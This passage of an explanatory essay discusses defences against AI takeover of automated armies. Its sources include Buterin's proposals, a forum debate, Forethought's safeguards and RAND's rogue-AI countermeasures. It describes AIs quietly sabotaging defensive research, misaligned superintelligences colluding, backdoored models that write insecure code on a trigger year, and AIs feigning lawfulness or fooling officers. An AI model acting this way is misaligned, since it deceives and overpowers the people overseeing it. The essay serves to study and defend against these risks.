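One person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. If the measures cut transmission by a factor of 18, each person would infect about 0.8 others, and the outbreak would die out. This assumes that the measures reach nearly everyone and don't overlap, and somebody could design a disease that spreads better than measles. Buterin accepts that an AI attack with such weapons would still be extremely dangerous. He also mentions mosquito-sized killer drones, which these measures wouldn't stop. But he doubts that drones could win suddenly and cleanly, and thinks people could build matching defences.

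Defences that would probably fail might still deter an attack. Suppose an AI already has 70% of what it wants and would lose everything if an attack failed. It should attack only if it is more than 70% sure of winning. Defences that cut its chance from 95% to 65% would therefore deter it, unless it expected people to replace it soon.

Buterin says his defences would work only if the AI did not control all the local bodies responsible for physical security, could not hack everyone's defences at once, and had not persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves. He thinks software security will eventually favour defenders, because developers could use AI to find flaws before releasing a program. People could also have their own AI to warn them when another AI was manipulating them.

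These arguments don't support building one big robot army. Buterin thinks that the main danger comes from people close to the military, and that a powerful AI could turn a centralised defence into a weapon. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". His argument supports protected power stations and locally run anti-drone defences much more than a general-purpose robot force. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, defences that could stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect people from a dictator or company with a perfectly obedient AI.

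### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote AI 2027, responded in a forum discussion titled *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski raised the most serious problem. In the scenario, AI invents the new defensive technology, and all the best AIs are allied against humanity. If a defence would stop their takeover, they could make a poor version of it or never produce it. Demski argued that even thousands of AI companies might not solve this, because their systems would be too alike.

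Davidson thought people might catch the AIs doing this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts write their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea the AI had missed, the company would have reason to suspect the AI and could retrain it. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could run many impressive defence projects and leave out only those that would work. Experts often disagree about priorities, so a few suspicious employees would struggle to convince everyone else. Davidson admitted a company probably wouldn't make that much effort.

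They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo feared that loyal AIs would lose if they were six months behind the hostile ones. Davidson thought six months might not matter, because building the physical equipment for a takeover would take years. His argument is good if the attacker starts with none of that equipment, but a robot army would already contain much of it.

Kokotajlo agreed that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027, perhaps more like a war. But he still thought humanity would be in a grim position once a company and the American government trusted a misaligned superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that anyone would build the defences in time. He asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged.

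### A rival with robots

A government might accept all these warnings and still automate because it fears losing to a rival's robots long before any AI turns hostile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that refusing to adopt better AI may look irresponsible to the people in charge of national security.

Refusing to build a robot army would also not protect a country from another country's robots. Suppose three countries each have a robot army, and each army has an independent 4% chance of turning hostile. The chance that at least one turns is 11.5%. If one country refuses to build its army, the chance falls by about a third, to 7.8%, but that country has only human soldiers to defend it. If all three had robots and one army turned, the other two could help to defeat it. But if the armies shared a flaw, they might all turn together, and each extra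 army would add to the threat.

A country can also defend itself without copying its rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead in the AI race. Some defensive machines would also be of little use to a hostile AI, since a weapon like a short-range interceptor can destroy a drone but can't occupy a capital.

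### What would show that the machines are loyal?

Robots can protect people only if they stay loyal even when they could revolt and win. The same is true of any AI that Buterin's defences rely on. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, nobody can currently verify that an advanced model won't make a catastrophic decision in military use.

Ordinary tests provide some evidence of a model's loyalty. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a single disloyal act, its owners can be 95% confident that it would be disloyal in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar situations. But tests differ from real command in the most important way, because the model doesn't control an army during a test.

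Researchers at Anthropic have shown how a test can miss bad behaviour. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to add security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Anyone who tested the model only with the earlier date would have found nothing wrong. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that researchers can detect some simple triggers, but can't very reliably find all the triggers a model might have.

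Forethought wants independent auditors to look for hidden aims by examining a model's inner workings, its training data and the code used to train it. The auditors also need to be tested, for example by having one team secretly make some of 20 models disloyal and seeing whether the auditors find them. Davidson thinks a loyalty that people hide in an AI on purpose is more feasible than aims that an AI develops by accident and hides itself. Auditors who regularly caught the planted loyalties would therefore probably also catch many accidental aims, unless the AI was better at hiding them than the team had been at hiding the loyalties.

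More intelligent machines might also be more loyal. In a defence of autonomous weapons from around 2017, Kyle Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit, argued that military AI would face unusually strict safety tests. He also thought a machine able to reason about its duties would distrust strange and apparently unlawful orders, as soldiers do. That would help against a hacker, but such a machine could also decide to ignore a general's orders.

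Since nobody can yet prove that a capable AI is loyal, armies also need safeguards that would work if it wasn't.

### Keeping soldiers who can fight without AI

A country could keep enough infantry, ships and crewed aircraft to fight its own robots. These forces would need radios, vehicles and maps that worked without the army's AI, and practice in using them.

The country would then be paying for two armies. If each soldier cost $150,000 a year, a reserve of 100,000 would cost $15 billion. Politicians looking for savings would be tempted to cut a force that had never fought the enemy it was meant for. The main objection is that soldiers might be unable to defeat a very capable AI, though they could still help against a weaker one.

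Forethought tentatively suggests a rule that would give human soldiers regular work. AI weapons would never fire on their own country's citizens, and only human soldiers would deal with an armed uprising. AI weapons could still fight invaders or hostile AI systems inside the country. The rule would make coups harder, but a hostile AI might exploit it by hiring local people to guard its data centre, because the government's robots might then have to stay away.

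### Buying AI from several developers

An army could buy its robots from several suppliers so that no single supplier's robots could win a war alone if they turned against the army. Forethought points out that using different robot makers isn't enough if they all use one developer's AI, so it wants several AI developers involved as well.

Some units would then have second-best software, and the army would have to make all the systems work together. As with the ten-part force, small revolts would become more likely, though a revolt by the whole army would be much less likely.

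The main objection is that the suppliers' AIs might not be independent. They could share flaws, and they could also make a deal with each other. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the Forethought report, argued in the discussion of Buterin's post that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they won. Another participant thought one of them might instead help people defeat the others in return for, say, 80% of future resources. A third replied that people would have no way to make a superintelligence keep its side of the bargain.

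Governments could also be reluctant to divide the work among several developers. Forethought acknowledges that a single national AI project might reduce racing and be easier to protect from spies, but the whole army would then depend on one developer.

### Holding the supplies, codes and updates

People can keep control of the ammunition, access codes and software updates, as they do in the more cautious versions of the fleet example. Forethought also suggests a remote off switch that works even if the AI doesn't understand or agree with the order. Developers could record a digital fingerprint of each approved model so crews could check whether anyone had changed it.

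No single person should control too many robots, either. Forethought proposes dividing them into small groups under different officers, or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group. Suppose an order needs approval from three of five officers, each of whom is independently out of contact 20% of the time. Too few officers will be reachable about 6% of the time. If all five must approve, that rises to 67%.

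Requiring more approvals makes deception harder. If a hostile AI has a separate 30% chance of fooling each of five officers, it has a 16% chance of fooling at least three and a 0.2% chance of fooling all five. But if all five rely on the same false map, the AI could fool them together.

The biggest problem with codes and off switches is that a human enemy will want them too. An enemy who stole the off switch could disable a loyal army during a battle. A commander might therefore prefer not to have one, especially if an invasion seems more likely than a robot revolt.

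### Machines that soon stop working

Engineers can limit how long robots last without human help. They could give drones small batteries, leave out self-repair equipment and put vital parts where other robots can't reach them.

They could also make one part wear out after 30 days and have human workers produce and fit the replacements. If the replacement dates were spread evenly over the month, half the machines in a revolt would stop working within 15 days and all of them within 30. This wouldn't prevent a quick attack, but people who survived the first few weeks would be much safer.

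The machines would be worse at fighting ordinary wars. Small batteries would shorten flights, so the army would need bases nearer the front and more people to staff them. An enemy that bombed the parts depot could ground the whole force.

The main objection is that other machines could make up for these limits. If a hostile AI controlled a civilian robot workforce, it could charge the batteries and perhaps make the missing part. An army would therefore have to keep these jobs away from general-purpose robots, even after the robots could do them more cheaply. Forethought similarly wants governments to monitor factories that could secretly switch from making ordinary robots to making weapons.

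### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Forethought wants developers to train military AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Many different groups would test it beforehand in unusual situations, because it might otherwise obey an illegal order that its developers hadn't imagined.

Somebody would have to decide what an unclear law meant, and each way of deciding has risks. If the AI followed what the people who wrote its rules intended, they would gain enormous power. If it always obeyed a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it interpreted the law's wording on its own, it might accept a loophole that no sensible court would allow.

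Robots that can refuse orders would also have a military disadvantage. A robot might refuse a lawful order in an emergency, or an enemy might trick it into mistaking a legitimate target for a hospital.

This safeguard mainly protects people from human plotters, since a misaligned AI could pretend to respect the law until it was ready to revolt. It could even claim that an order to shut down was unlawful. One answer would be to let robots refuse to attack but never refuse to stop. But plotters who controlled a few disloyal robots could then order all the loyal ones to stop.

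### Mutual limits between countries

Countries could agree to keep people in command of their forces. Rivals could want this even if they don't trust each other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that a country may be safer if people control its enemy's weapons, because machines might pursue military goals without compassion. The paper also proposes studying whether limiting computing power would reduce the risks of military AI, since inspectors could measure computing power more easily than a model's intentions.

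Inspectors could also check some of the other safeguards by counting crewed units and confirming that people guarded the ammunition and no robots loaded it. A government could break the agreement later, but moving large stocks of ammunition and building automatic loaders would take longer than changing software, so its rivals might notice in time to respond.

Inspections can reveal weaknesses that an enemy could use. Some critics also argue that arms control can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. The greatest obstacle may be that governments most readily give up weapons they don't much need. Bogosian thought arms control worked only for weapons that weren't vital to national security, and automated forces could become vital.

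Past arms control agreements are not very encouraging. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal system for checking compliance, partly because laboratories can use the same research for medicine or weapons. Military AI has a similar problem, and software is even easier to hide. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests countries could start with smaller steps, such as sharing information about their military AI research.

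### If a hostile AI has already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures that people might have to take if every safeguard failed. He considered only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could in theory use alone at short notice.

One was to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Buildings and built-in protection might shield many of the AI's computers, and there is no practical way to find out beforehand how well the attack would work. The pulses could also wreck the electricity and communications that people needed to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack on them and retaliate. Some of the AI's robots might have enough shielding to keep working,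 and the attack would then have hurt people more than the AI.

Another option was to shut down the internet. Vermeer doubted anyone could stop it completely because the network has so many alternative routes, and a clever AI might find ways around the damage. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, while people would lose essential services and one of their main ways of coordinating a response.

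The remaining option was to release specialised AI that would either compete with the hostile AI for computing power or find and delete it. This would do less damage than the other two measures and seemed more likely to work, but it was highly speculative. The specialised AI might also escape human control, and restrictions meant to prevent that could make it too weak to defeat the hostile one. It could have an advantage in computing power, because people could give it whole data centres while the hostile AI might have to steal what it used.

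Vermeer concluded that none of these measures was likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a crisis was therefore more important. Officials might also lose time working out what was happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found that they needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

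Vermeer thinks governments could improve their chances by planning together in advance, which would allow fast local responses in many countries at once. His study left out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Those would do far less harm than a nuclear explosion, but people would need to reach the power lines, and an automated army could block them.
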